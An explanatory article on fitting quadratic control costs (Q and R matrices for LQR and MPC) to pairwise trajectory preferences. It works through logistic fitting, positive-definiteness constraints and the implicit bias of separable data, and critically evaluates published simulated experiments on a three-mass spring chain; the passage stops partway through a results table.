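# Learning a quadratic cost function from pairwise trajectory preferences: what held-out pair accuracy shows

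## What is a quadratic cost, and what does a preference between trajectories say about it?

A quadratic cost is a formula that scores the behaviour of a controlled machine. It squares the machine's deviations from its target and the effort used to correct them, multiplies each square by a weight, and adds the results. A lower total means better behaviour. Control engineers have designed feedback controllers with quadratic costs for decades because, once someone has chosen the weights, a computer can find the controller that minimises the total.

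Choosing the weights is difficult. One alternative is to show a person pairs of recorded runs, ask which run in each pair looks better, and have a computer search for weights that reproduce the answers. Researchers then usually count how often the learned cost picks the same run as the person on new pairs. How far a high count shows that the computer has found what the person wanted depends on what "found" means, which requires some definitions.

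### The cost and the controller

Let the state x be a column of numbers that describes the machine at one instant (positions and velocities, say), and let the input u be a column of numbers that the controller can set, such as forces. In a linear system the next state follows from the present one by the rule

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k),

where k counts time steps and the fixed matrices A and B come from the physics of the machine. A trajectory is a finite sequence of states and inputs that obeys this rule. If the target is the origin, where state and input are both zero, the quadratic cost of a trajectory of N steps is

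φ = Σ ( x(k)' Q x(k) + u(k)' R u(k) ), summed over k = 0, …, N−1,

where the prime turns a column into a row. Q and R are the weight matrices. Both are positive definite, which means that x'Qx and u'Ru are above zero for every x and u other than zero, so any departure from the target costs something. The diagonal entries of Q are prices on the squares of the individual states. An off-diagonal entry prices a combination: with position and velocity as the two states, a positive one makes it dearer to be off target and moving further away than to be off target and coming back.

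The smallest possible case has one state, one input and the rule x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), so that Q and R shrink to single numbers q and r. Here are two ways of bringing such a machine from 4 to 0, over three steps:

| Run | States | Inputs | Σx² | Σu² | φ at q = 1, r = 1 | φ at q = 3, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4, 0, 0 | −4, 0, 0 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Slow | 4, 2, 1 | −2, −1, −1 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 69 |

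At equal weights, the slow run has the lower cost because it uses less motor effort. Tripling the weight on deviation reverses the order. The two runs have equal cost when 16q + 16r = 21q + 6r, that is, when q = 2r. So if a person prefers the fast run, and their preferences follow a cost of this form, then q is more than twice r. We can't infer anything more from that preference, so q could be 2.1 times r or 2,000 times r. With more states and inputs, φ is still a weighted sum of the entries of Q and R, and each answer restricts those entries to one side of a plane.

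The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is one of two standard methods for turning a cost into behaviour. It minimises the cost over an infinite run, with no limits on states or inputs, and always gives a rule of the form u = −Kx. The gain matrix K follows from A, B, Q and R by a routine calculation. In the one-state example, q = r = 1 gives K ≈ 0.62, so the controller removes 62% of the remaining deviation at every step. Raising q to 3 increases that to 79%.

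LQR does not account for limits on how hard a real motor can push, but model predictive control (MPC) does. At each time step, MPC searches for the lowest-cost trajectory over the next N steps that respects those limits, applies only the first input of that plan, and then plans again from the machine's new state. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) writes the classical MPC cost with a third matrix, P, which penalizes the final state of the plan.

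### Why ask for comparisons

Even a small system can have many weights in its quadratic cost. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain of three masses joined by springs, with a force on each of the two outer masses. This system has six states and two inputs, so the symmetric matrices Q and R hold 21 and 3 free numbers, and nobody has direct intuitions about 24 such numbers. El Hasnaouy and colleagues also point out that there is often no immediate relation between the parameters of an MPC cost and what the machine does. MPC replans at every step, so the machine's actual run need not match any single plan the controller computed.

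In practice, someone tries one setting after another until the result looks right. An optimiser could do this instead if it had a numerical measure of success, and Krupa and colleagues list several methods that work this way. But they say that in many industrial applications such a measure is hard or impossible to write down, and the only guide is an expert's opinion of how a run looked.

That expert may find it easier to compare two runs than to state a cost. Bemporad and Piga (2019), in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, argue that picking the best of many options requires valuing each one, and therefore a clear objective, whereas judging one option better than another does not. They cite findings from neuroscience and consumer psychology that people choose better between two options than among many. This support is fairly loose, because those findings concern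 the number of options and not the judging of machines.

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) reports a closer case, in which 18 people in one study and 14 in another taught a robot how to serve a drink. Participants rated answering "this one, that one or about equal" as slightly but consistently easier than placing a slider to show how much better one path was. The robot learned more per question from the slider, while a plain choice between two paths carries at most one bit of information.

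A cost can also be learned from demonstrations, in which the person performs the task. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives reasons to distrust them. An arm with many joints is hard to steer by remote control, so the demonstration may be clumsy in ways the person didn't intend. Even a skilled demonstration can mislead. Bıyık cites work suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. A cost fitted to their own driving would then be wrong.

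### From a preference to a percentage

A pairwise preference consists of two trajectories and a label, which is 1 if the person preferred the first and 0 otherwise. El Hasnaouy and colleagues accept only same-start pairs, in which both trajectories begin in the same initial state, because a preference between trajectories with different starts may not help determine the weights. In the one-state machine, for example, anyone would prefer a run that stays at rest on the target to one that starts at 4 and moves toward it. The run at rest has φ = 0 whatever q and r are, and every other run has φ above zero, so this preference doesn't rule out any possible weights.

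People are not perfectly consistent, and a model of their answers should leave room for that. The Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of preferring trajectory T to trajectory S a logistic function of the difference in cost:

P(T preferred to S) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(T) − φ(S))).

If two runs have equal costs, the probability of preferring either one is one half. In the table above, at q = r = 1, the slow run's cost is lower by 5, which gives a 99.3% probability that the person prefers it. Dividing both weights by ten reduces the gap to 0.5 and the probability to 62%, although the slow run still has the lower cost. The overall size of the weights therefore represents how reliably the person answers, while their ratio determines which run has the lower cost. Krupa and colleagues use the same formula, which they call logistic regression, and fit Q and R by maximizing the probability of the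 recorded answers.

The cost is fitted to the training pairs, which exclude the held-out pairs. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which the learned cost is lower on the trajectory the person preferred, so a cost that orders 475 of 500 held-out pairs correctly has an accuracy of 95% on them. Pair accuracy ignores margins, so a prediction made with a probability of 51% counts as much as one made with 99%.

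### Where the method comes from

The earliest work considered here on inferring a cost from comparisons is Kingston and Egerstedt's *Comparing Apples and Oranges Through Partial Orders* (2009). They wanted robots to imitate human movements, but a robot's body differs from a person's, so they needed a measure of similarity that matched people's judgments. To test the idea, they showed an audience of thirteen photographs of nine apples, two at a time, and asked which apple was more like an orange. They described each apple by 15 measurements, such as colour, width and stem length, and looked for a cost on those measurements that agreed with the answers.

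Kingston and Egerstedt analyzed two kinds of cost: a weighted sum of an apple's measurements, with unknown weights, and the distance from an unknown ideal apple. Under both, each answer to a pairwise comparison confines the unknowns to one side of a plane, and a series of answers confines them to a region with flat sides. The quadratic cost of control theory is a weighted sum in which the measurements are the squares and products of states and inputs, added up along the trajectory. Its ideal is known to be the origin.

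Roboticists applied the same reasoning to motion. They usually speak of a reward, which is a cost with its sign reversed, and often write it as a weighted sum of features that an expert has picked, for example speed or distance to an obstacle. Bıyık applies comparisons to simulated driving, household robots and exoskeletons for the legs, and a large part of his thesis goes into choosing which pairs to show, because each answer contributes so little. (Preference-based training of large language models, which Krupa and colleagues mention as a common application, is a relative.)

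Controller tuning also uses comparisons, but its methods have a different origin. In Bemporad and Piga's method, later named GLISp, a person compares the results of two settings of the tuning parameters. The algorithm fits a smooth function over the *settings* that agrees with the answers so far, and uses it to propose the next setting to compare with the current favourite. *C-GLISp* (2021) extended the method to problems with unknown constraints and applied it to calibrating controllers. More recently, *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (2025) includes a vehicle example and compares the resulting vertical acceleration and pitch rate.

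GLISp learns a function that maps tuning parameters to quality, and uses it to guide the search for good ones. Krupa and colleagues instead learned a function of the trajectory itself, so that an MPC controller can minimise it directly. El Hasnaouy and colleagues added ways of choosing the pairs so that the person has to compare fewer of them.

### Predict, control, recover

Someone who fits Q and R to a person's preferences may want to *predict* further preferences, *control* the machine well by that person's standards, or *recover* the true Q and R. They might want the true Q and R to learn what the person cares about, or to reuse the cost on another machine with a different A and B.

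Pair accuracy measures how well the learned cost predicts preferences. The natural measure of control is regret, the difference in a run's true cost between the controller built on the learned cost and the best controller. To measure recovery, one compares the learned and true weight matrices, allowing for a common factor, since doubling every weight changes neither the order of any two trajectories nor the best controller.

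These can come apart even in the one-state example. Suppose that the person's true weights are q = 3 and r = 1, and let LQR drive the machine from 4 over an unlimited run:

| Learned q, r | Orders the fast and slow runs correctly | Gain K | True cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | yes | 0.79 | 60.7 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | no | 0.62 | 63.4 | 2.7 |
| 100, 1 | yes | 0.99 | 63.7 | 3.0 |

The weights in the last row are off by a factor of 33 but still rank the pair correctly. Those in the middle row are off by a factor of 3 and rank it incorrectly, yet they yield a slightly better controller. A single pair is a weak test. With more pairs, the weights in the last row would eventually rank one incorrectly, provided some pairs compared a very abrupt run with a slightly gentler one.

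Wilde and colleagues measure recovery by the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, control by the reward obtained with the learned weights relative to the best possible, and prediction by the likelihood of a user's answers to validation questions. In simulated driving with ten features, 20 well-chosen slider questions brought the cosine to 0.86 and the relative reward to 1, so the robot behaved optimally even though the learned weights were still noticeably wrong. This may be partly because the paths came from a fixed set of 200, so many different weights would select the same path.

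They also note that computing the cosine or the relative reward requires the true weights, which are known only in simulation. With real users, researchers have the validation answers but not the true weights, which largely explains why they report prediction accuracy.

Some papers deliberately aim only to get the ranking right. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores a learned reward by comparing its ranking of trajectories with the true reward's, partly because training a controller on every candidate would take too many resources. Its stated aim is to find rewards that are aligned in this sense, rather than rewards that can train policies. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) likewise chooses questions to narrow the candidates to rewards that all produce the same ranking, after which further questions have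 no value.

Krupa and colleagues want to go from predicting preferences to control, and they acknowledge that this step is uncertain. If the data set is rich enough and the fit succeeds, they write, "the hope is" that the person would prefer the trajectory that minimises the learned cost to any other, including trajectories not in the data.

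## How is a quadratic cost fitted to pairwise preferences?

Krupa and colleagues treat the fit as a classification problem, where the task is to predict which of two trajectories the person preferred. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, can do this because a quadratic cost is linear in its weights, even though it squares the states and inputs.

### Each answer cuts the space of weights in half

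For example, a cart on a track has a state made up of its position p and velocity v. Its input u is a push that changes the velocity, so p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k) and v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k). The cart starts at rest, two units from its target, and has three steps to get there. A gentle run uses the pushes −1, 0, 1 and passes through the states (2, 0), (2, −1) and (1, −1). An abrupt run uses −2, 2, 0 and passes through (2, 0), (2, −2) and (0, 0). Both runs end at rest on the target, but the abrupt run gets there a step earlier.

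At any one step the state costs x'Qx = Q₁₁p² + 2Q₁₂pv + Q₂₂v². Every entry of Q multiplies a number that depends only on the trajectory, so adding up the steps gives

φ = ⟨Q, Σxx'⟩ + ⟨R, Σuu'⟩,

where the angle brackets mean "multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add the products". Σxx' and Σuu' are the moment matrices of the trajectory. For the cart, Σxx' has Σp² and Σv² on its diagonal and Σpv in the other two places, while Σuu' is the single number Σu²:

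| Run | Σp² | Σpv | Σv² | Σu² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 8 | −4 | 4 | 8 |
| Gentle | 9 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Abrupt minus gentle | −1 | −1 | 2 | 6 |

The last row is the moment difference of the pair, d. The shared starting state adds the same amount to both runs, so it cancels. If the person prefers the abrupt run, and their preferences follow a quadratic cost, then the abrupt run must have the lower cost:

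−Q₁₁ − 2Q₁₂ + 2Q₂₂ + 6R < 0.

The weights that make the left side zero form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions. It passes through the origin because the expression has no constant term. We learn from the person's answer which side of the hyperplane the true weights are on.

The same holds for any linear or nonlinear machine, as long as the cost is quadratic. If the vector w contains all the distinct weights, and the off-diagonal entries of d are doubled because each occurs twice in its matrix, then the difference in cost between the two trajectories is w·d. For the three-mass system, w has 24 entries, with 21 from Q (6 diagonal and 15 off-diagonal) and 3 from R (2 diagonal and 1 off-diagonal). Each answer rules out half the space of possible weights. The weights consistent with every answer form a cone with flat sides, called the consistent set. The final-state matrix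 P that El Hasnaouy and colleagues include would add up to 21 more dimensions without changing the argument, since the cost is linear in P too.

### The loss

Let d be the moments of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the person's answer a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(w·d)). For example, if Q is the identity matrix and R = 0.25, the abrupt run has a cost of 14 and the gentle one 11.5, so the model assigns a probability of 7.6% to the person preferring the abrupt run.

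To measure how badly the model did, Krupa and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss. For a label p, which is 1 or 0, and a predicted probability p̂ that the label is 1, it is

L(p, p̂) = −p log p̂ − (1 − p) log(1 − p̂).

One of the two terms is always zero. The other is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. An answer to which the model gave 99% adds 0.01 to the loss, one at 50% adds 0.69, and the cart answer at 7.6% adds 2.58. The full problem is to choose the parameters θ, from which the computer builds Q and R, so as to minimise

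ρ‖θ‖² + the average of L over all training pairs.

The first term is a regulariser, which penalises large parameters. Krupa and colleagues set ρ to 10⁻⁶, and El Hasnaouy and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁴.

### Why learn one cost per trajectory?

Krupa and colleagues explain that the straightforward machine-learning approach would be to train a function, typically a neural network, that takes both trajectories as input, and to feed its output into the logistic formula. Such a function would be more flexible than a quadratic cost and could fit any pattern of answers, even a circular one in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A. But it wouldn't score individual trajectories, so a controller would have no cost to minimise.

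The exponent is therefore restricted to a difference between two values of the same function, one for each trajectory. The model then predicts that the trajectory with the lowest value is preferred to every other, and MPC searches for that trajectory. Under this restriction, if someone's preferences really are circular, the fit has to treat some of their answers as mistakes.

This doesn't yet require the function to be quadratic. Krupa and colleagues also allow neural networks, but they warn that the resulting MPC controller is not guaranteed to be stable without further precautions. A quadratic cost also makes the controller's plans easier to compute. For a linear machine with limits on its inputs, finding the best plan is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers can solve quickly enough to repeat at every time step.

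### Keeping the matrices positive definite

The loss does not constrain Q and R to be positive definite. A large negative Q₂₂ would easily satisfy the cart inequality, but a controller that minimised the resulting cost would speed up needlessly.

To prevent this, Krupa and colleagues write each matrix as its Cholesky decomposition LL', where L has only zeros above its diagonal, and let the solver adjust the entries of L. Since x'LL'x is the squared length of L'x, it can't be negative, and it is positive for every nonzero x if no diagonal entry of L is zero. They require the diagonal entries to be at least 0.01. L has as many free entries as the symmetric matrix it encodes, so θ still contains 24 numbers.

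The loss is convex in Q and R, so every local minimum is global, but the encoding makes it non-convex in L. For example, with a single weight q = a² and a pair with d = −5, the loss is log(1 + exp(−5a²)). This equals 0.69 at a = 0 but 0.007 at both a = 1 and a = −1, so the loss is higher between two low points. In general, a solver can get stuck in a poor local minimum of a non-convex function. The usual remedy is to run it from several starting points, and Krupa and colleagues train every cost from 20 random ones.

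For a quadratic cost, however, the encoding is fairly harmless. In *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022) prove that local minima of a re-encoded problem correspond to local minima of the original for every continuous loss exactly when the encoding is "open", meaning that it maps neighbourhoods to neighbourhoods. The Cholesky encoding more than meets this condition. According to *Riemannian Geometry of Symmetric Positive Definite Matrices via Cholesky Decomposition* (2019), each positive definite matrix has exactly one factor L with a positive diagonal, and the correspondence is smooth in both directions. So, away from the bounds, any L where the gradient of the loss is zero gives a Q and R where the gradient of the convex loss is also zero, and that point is a global minimum.

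The problem remains convex with the bounds and the regulariser. The square of each diagonal entry of L is a concave function of Q, so requiring it to exceed a threshold leaves a convex set of matrices. The squared entries of L add up to the trace of LL', the sum of its diagonal entries. The penalty ρ‖θ‖² is therefore ρ times the combined traces of Q and R, which is linear in the weights. Every point where the solver can properly converge is thus a global minimum.

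The lower bound of 0.01 helps keep gradient descent away from a = 0. In the example above, the loss is highest at that point, but its slope is zero, so gradient descent would stay there. Levin and colleagues find the same pattern in a related encoding that squares the entries of a unit vector, where false resting points can occur only if an entry is zero.

### One pair by hand

Suppose that the person preferred the abrupt run of the cart, and start again from Q equal to the identity and R = 0.25. Call the entries of Q's factor a (top left), b (bottom left) and c (bottom right), and let R = ℓ². The starting values are a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. In these parameters, the cost of the abrupt run minus that of the gentle run is

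−a² − 2ab + 2b² + 2c² + 6ℓ² = 2.5.

The slopes of this expression with respect to a, b, c and ℓ are −2, −2, 4 and 6. To get the slopes of the loss, multiply each by 0.924, the probability that the model wrongly gave to the other answer. Gradient descent then moves each parameter against its slope. With a step size of 0.05, a rises to 1.092, b rises to 0.092, c falls to 0.815 and ℓ falls to 0.223. (The regulariser is too small to affect these digits.) Multiplying the factors out again gives the new weights:

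| | Q₁₁ | Q₁₂ | Q₂₂ | R | Probability of the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 8% |
| After one step | 1.19 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 44% |
| After two steps | 1.34 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 61% |

After two steps, the cost orders the pair correctly. It now penalizes deviation in position more, and speed and effort less, as expected from a preference for the abrupt run. Q₁₂ has also moved away from zero, though the person's answer didn't require this, since a diagonal Q with entries 4 and 1, together with R = 0.1, would also order the pair correctly. Gradient descent changes every parameter that affects the cost difference, whether or not the person cares about the corresponding feature of the motion.

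With many pairs, the computer averages their gradients. Krupa and colleagues first run 200 steps of Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. They then run up to 1,000 iterations of L-BFGS-B, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and keeps the parameters within their bounds. On a laptop, a fit took one to three seconds on average, depending on the data set.

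The 20 restarts can finish in different places even if every resting point is a global minimum, because the solver has a limited number of iterations and the loss can be almost level over a wide range of weights. Krupa and colleagues keep the result with the highest accuracy on the test pairs, so the choice of cost depends on the test pairs, which are therefore not strictly held out. El Hasnaouy and colleagues fit only twice, from a random start and from the previous solution, and keep the cost whose controller has the shorter worst-case settling time. They note that in a real application the person would also have to make this choice.

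### When some cost fits every answer

In the first experiment of Krupa and colleagues, the labels come from a known quadratic cost without any noise, so at least one cost orders every pair correctly. No finite weights minimize the logistic loss on such data, which are called separable. If w orders every pair correctly, then so does 2w, and its doubled cost differences move all the predicted probabilities closer to 1, which lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as the weights keep growing but never reaches it.

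*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that, in this situation, gradient descent makes the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction, meaning the ratios between them, converges to that of the maximum-margin solution. This solution is the shortest vector w that separates the two sides of every comparison by at least 1. The direction converges there because the gradient of a pair fades as its cost difference grows, so the pairs with the smallest cost differences determine the direction. Convergence is very slow, since the distance to the limit typically shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the direction is the meaningful object in such problems,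 because no finite weights minimize the loss.

In the method of Krupa and colleagues, the regulariser stops the growth. For the one-state machine from the previous section, a preference for the fast run over the slow run meant that q had to be more than 2r, and the moment difference was −5 for the states and 10 for the input. Fitting this single preference gives q ≈ 3.1 with ρ = 10⁻⁶ and q ≈ 2.2 with ρ = 10⁻⁴, so a penalty a hundred times stronger shrinks q by less than a third. In both cases r falls to 0.0001, the lowest value that the bound of 0.01 on its factor allows, because any weight on effort counts against the preferred run.

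With the weaker penalty, q is about 31,000 times r, but the person's answer supports this ratio no better than it supports a ratio of 3. After a single question, the fitted model also gives that answer a probability of 99.99998%. The overall size of the weights should represent how reliably the person answers, but here it comes from ρ. When some answers conflict, the size can represent reliability again, because the loss can then have a finite minimum without any penalty.

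Krupa and colleagues also require the top-left entry of Q to be at least 1. They explain that this limits the freedom to scale the matrices and avoids very small parameters. Because it is only a lower bound, it doesn't stop the weights from growing.

The regulariser affects the ratios between the weights as well as their size. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result by Rosset and others that, as the penalty added to a logistic-type loss shrinks to zero, the solution takes the direction with the largest margin, measured in the penalty's norm. Here the penalty is on the traces of Q and R, so by the same reasoning the fit should approach the matrices with the smallest combined trace that separate every pair by at least 1. These may differ from the person's weights, and they depend on the units of measurement because the combined trace adds the weight on squared position to the weight on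 squared force. Recording positions in centimetres instead of metres can therefore give a different cost from the same answers.

Factoring the matrix can push in this direction even without a penalty. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied gradient descent on a matrix written as UU', with data that some positive semidefinite matrix separates. If the updates and gradients settle into fixed directions, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for the same smallest-trace problem. This is suggestive, but the theorem assumes a full square U and plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam change the limit. For AdaGrad, a relative of Adam, Gunasekar and colleagues find that the limit can depend on the starting point and the step size. So if the solver stops before a penalty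 as weak as 10⁻⁶ takes effect, the random start may affect the weights.

### Fitting with a margin

One can avoid the runaway scale by asking for a fixed gap between the two costs. Masti, Basciani and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins*, do this for digital twins, which are software models of real systems that can also choose what the system should do next. Their program resembles Rank-SVM, a method for learning rankings. It minimises

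Σεᵢ + a regulariser, subject to f(preferred) − f(other) ≤ −δ + εᵢ and εᵢ ≥ 0 for every pair i,

where f is the learned cost, δ is the required gap, and the slack εᵢ is the amount by which pair i falls short of it. Without the gap, a cost of zero for every decision would satisfy all the constraints. The slacks allow for occasional inconsistent answers.

For training, Masti and colleagues replace the constraints with the hinge loss, max(0, f(preferred) − f(other) + δ). With δ = 1, the cart pair has a hinge loss of 3.5 at the starting weights. The loss falls to zero once the abrupt run's cost is at least 1 lower than the other run's, and the pair then stops affecting the fit. Separable data therefore have a finite solution, whose scale depends on δ. If the regulariser is the trace, δ is 1 and the penalty is weak, this is the smallest-trace solution that the logistic fit should also approach.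 The two methods differ more when answers conflict. The logistic loss then gives a probability for each answer, which the hinge loss does not. El Hasnaouy and colleagues use these probabilities to find pairs whose outcome the model can't yet predict.

A margin-based fit also doesn't need a Cholesky factor. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (2020) uses a hinge loss with slacks to learn a matrix that defines a distance, and imposes positive semidefiniteness directly as a constraint. The result is a convex program that standard solvers can handle. In principle the logistic fit of Q and R could use the same approach, but it wouldn't work for costs given by a neural network.

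Masti and colleagues do use a neural network, but in a different role. It takes the current context and outputs a quadratic cost, ½u'Hu + q'u, where u is the decision and H = SS'. The linear term q'u lets the ideal decision be nonzero. S is a full square matrix, so many different choices of S give the same H. They argue that this makes training easier by creating many equally good minima, but they don't report testing this.

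Masti and colleagues' experiment assigns COVID-19 patients from nine counties to 23 medical facilities. It involves single decisions rather than trajectories. In place of a person, they used a formula that added the ordinary cost of an allocation to an artificial score for how acceptable people would find it. They then counted how often, in 52 contexts, the learned cost led to a better allocation by this formula than the ordinary cost did. The average was 48.4 with 448 correctly labelled pairs and 52 with 1,344. When they flipped 30% of the labels, the averages fell to 18.7 and 47.1.

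The comparison is lenient because the ordinary cost leaves out half of what the formula measures. The averages over seven runs are also unsteady, since with 1,344 pairs, flipping 20% of the labels did more damage than flipping 30%. Masti and colleagues report no logistic fit to the same data, so their results don't show which of the two losses recovers preferences better.

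## What happened when the method was tested on simulated preferences?

Despite their paper's title, Krupa and colleagues computed every label from a formula instead of asking a human expert to compare trajectories. In one experiment the formula was a quadratic cost, so the learned cost could in principle reproduce it exactly. In the other, the preferred run was the one that settled sooner, which is not a quadratic criterion.

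The researchers knew the formula that generated the preferences, so they could use it to score each learned controller as well as count correct predictions. But the formula always gives the same answer for the same pair, so neither experiment tests how the fit handles inconsistent answers. The experiments also don't test whether an engineer's opinion of a run resembles a quadratic cost.

### The masses and the data

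Both experiments use the chain of three masses from the first section. Krupa, Jaouani and colleagues (2021), in *A sparse ADMM-based solver for linear MPC subject to terminal quadratic constraint*, give its details: the outer masses weigh 1 kg and the middle one 0.5 kg, each spring has a stiffness of 2 N/m, and the controller acts every 0.2 seconds. With positions p, velocities v and forces F, the equations of motion in *Implementation of MPC in embedded systems using first order methods* (2021) come to

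dv₁/dt = 2(p₂ − 2p₁) + F₁

0.5 dv₂/dt = 2(p₁ + p₃ − 2p₂)

dv₃/dt = 2(p₂ − 2p₃) + F₂.

The terms 2p₁ and 2p₃ imply that another spring connects each outer mass to a fixed wall. There is no friction, so without a controller the masses would oscillate forever. Their slowest natural oscillation has a period of about five seconds. The controller has to bring the masses to rest at the origin, and it can move the middle one only through the springs.

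For the quadratic experiment, Krupa and colleagues simulated 50 trajectories of 10 steps, or two seconds, each. Every trajectory had its own random starting state, with positions up to 0.3 and velocities up to 0.05 in either direction. It also had its own LQR controller, built from random, mostly diagonal weight matrices with diagonal entries between 0.1 and 10. They then drew pairs at random from the 50 trajectories and labelled them with the true cost, which had

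Q = diag(40, 40, 40, 5, 5, 5) and R = diag(0.2, 0.2).

These weights penalize squared position 200 times as heavily as squared force. In the random matrices this ratio can't exceed 100, so even the most aggressive controller used to generate the data weighted position less heavily relative to force than the true cost does.

Each trajectory has its own random start, so the two trajectories in a pair don't share a starting point. El Hasnaouy and colleagues later required that they do. The 50 trajectories form only 1,225 different pairs, and Krupa and colleagues describe no separate trajectories for testing, so the 1,000 pairs in their largest training set and the 500 in their test set can't all have been different.

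The researchers trained on 20, 60, 100, 400 and 1,000 pairs. For each size, they kept the cost function with the best test accuracy out of 20 fits. They used it in an MPC controller that planned 10 steps ahead, with forces limited to 1 in either direction, and ran the controller for 30 steps from each of 200 random starting states. They scored each run by its quadratic cost over all 30 steps under the true Q and R.

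### Learning a cost that really is quadratic

In the table, every true cost is divided by the average for an MPC controller that used the true matrices. The random controller used new random matrices in each run.

| Cost used by MPC | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Average true cost | Highest true cost in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True matrices | – | – | 1.000 | 4.426 |
| Random matrices | – | 82.6% | 1.833 | 10.532 |
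| Learned from 20 pairs | 100% | 92.0% | 1.355 | 5.491 |
| Learned from 60 pairs | 100% | 94.8% | 1.108 | 4.598 |
| Learned from 100 pairs | 98% | 95.0% | 1.230 | 5.192 |
| Learned from 400 pairs | 100% | 99.4% | 1.043 | 4.536 |
| Learned from 1,000 pairs | 100% | 99.8% | 1.013 | 4.404 |

Random matrices that weren't fitted to any preferences ordered 82.6% of the test pairs correctly, so a learned cost should be compared with 82.6% rather than the 50% expected from guessing. Learning from 20 answers reduced the number of wrongly ordered test pairs from about 87 to 40 and closed more than half of the gap in average true cost between the random matrices and the true ones.

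With 1,000 pairs, the learned cost mispredicted one of the 500 test pairs, and its controller's cost was 1.3% higher than that of the controller using the true matrices. This is the best evidence in the paper that the method can work. The fit gives accurate predictions and good control when the preferences come from a quadratic cost and there are plenty of labels, all of them correct.

Going from 60 to 100 training pairs raised the test accuracy from 94.8% to 95.0%, which is one more pair out of 500. But the average true cost also rose, from 1.108 to 1.230, so the excess over the cost achieved with the true matrices more than doubled. Anyone choosing between the two learned cost functions by test accuracy would have picked the worse controller. I wouldn't read much into the exact size of the increase, because the table gives one selected fit for each training size, and Krupa and colleagues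 don't report how much the results vary between data sets. But it does show that a small gain in accuracy need not come with better control.

The 100-pair cost also ordered two of its own training pairs wrongly, and Krupa and colleagues don't comment on this 98% accuracy. The errors must come from the fitting procedure rather than the form of the cost, because the true Q and R satisfy every bound that the fit imposes and would have ordered all 100 pairs correctly. The solver may have stopped early, or the penalty on large weights may have kept them too small to separate two close pairs. Another of the 20 fits may also have ordered every training pair correctly but not been selected, because Krupa and colleagues chose among the fits by test accuracy.

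A true cost of 1.000 is a reference point, not a minimum. The MPC controller with the true matrices planned 10 steps ahead, but the score covered 30, so a controller with slightly different weights could in principle do better. In the worst of its 200 runs, the controller learned from 1,000 pairs did slightly better, at 4.404 against 4.426. The excess over 1.000 is therefore close to regret as defined earlier, but not identical to it.

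### The learned matrices did not look like the true ones

Krupa and colleagues write that with more data they obtain matrices that "capture the preference function", but they note that these do not necessarily resemble the true matrices, Q and R. Q and R are diagonal, whereas the learned matrices typically have significant off-diagonal entries.

These statements are compatible if capturing the preference function means ordering pairs the same way the function does. But to an engineer reading the learned matrices, large off-diagonal entries would suggest that the expert also cared about combinations that the formula does not include, such as two masses being displaced in the same direction.

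The off-diagonal entries are probably not just left over from the starting points, because Krupa and colleagues drew those from the same mostly diagonal matrices that they used to generate the data. Presumably the fit itself enlarged them. How large they became is unclear, since the paper neither prints the learned matrices nor gives a distance between them and the true ones. It also doesn't say whether they shrank as the training set grew. So for prediction and control there are numbers, and for recovery there is one remark. (How different the weights can be at a given accuracy is a question that can be worked out separately.)

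### Learning a preference for settling quickly

In the other experiment, Krupa and colleagues chose a criterion closer to what an engineer might look for in a plot. The preferred run is the one with the shorter settling time, which is the first step from which the vector of the three positions stays within 0.1 of the target. If both runs settle at the same step, the preferred run is the one with the lower peak force.

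No quadratic cost can reproduce this rule on every pair. Take the one-state machine from the first section, and suppose that it counts as settled once it stays within 1 of the target. Here are two runs, followed by the same runs at half the size:

| Run | States | Settles at step | States at half size | Settles at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 3 | 2, 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 1 |
| B | 4, 3, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 2, 1.5, 0.25, 0 | 2 |

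Run B settles first at full size, but run A settles first when both are halved. Halving a run divides its quadratic cost by exactly four, whatever the weights are, so a quadratic cost must order the two runs the same way at both sizes. It will therefore get one of these pairs wrong or give ties for both. At best, fitting can find a quadratic cost that agrees with the settling rule on most pairs.

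Krupa and colleagues lengthened the trajectories to 15 steps and changed the random controllers that generated them. The matrices were now strictly diagonal, with position weights between 5 and 20 and all other weights between 0.1 and 1. The resulting settling times varied, with a median of 6 steps and most within the 15. They also removed the limits on force in the 200 test runs so that the controllers could settle faster.

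| Cost used by MPC | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Median settling time | Longest settling time | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matrices | – | 83.17% | 10 | 21 | 0.52 |
| Learned from 20 pairs | 100% | 90.6% | 16 | over 30 | 0.51 |
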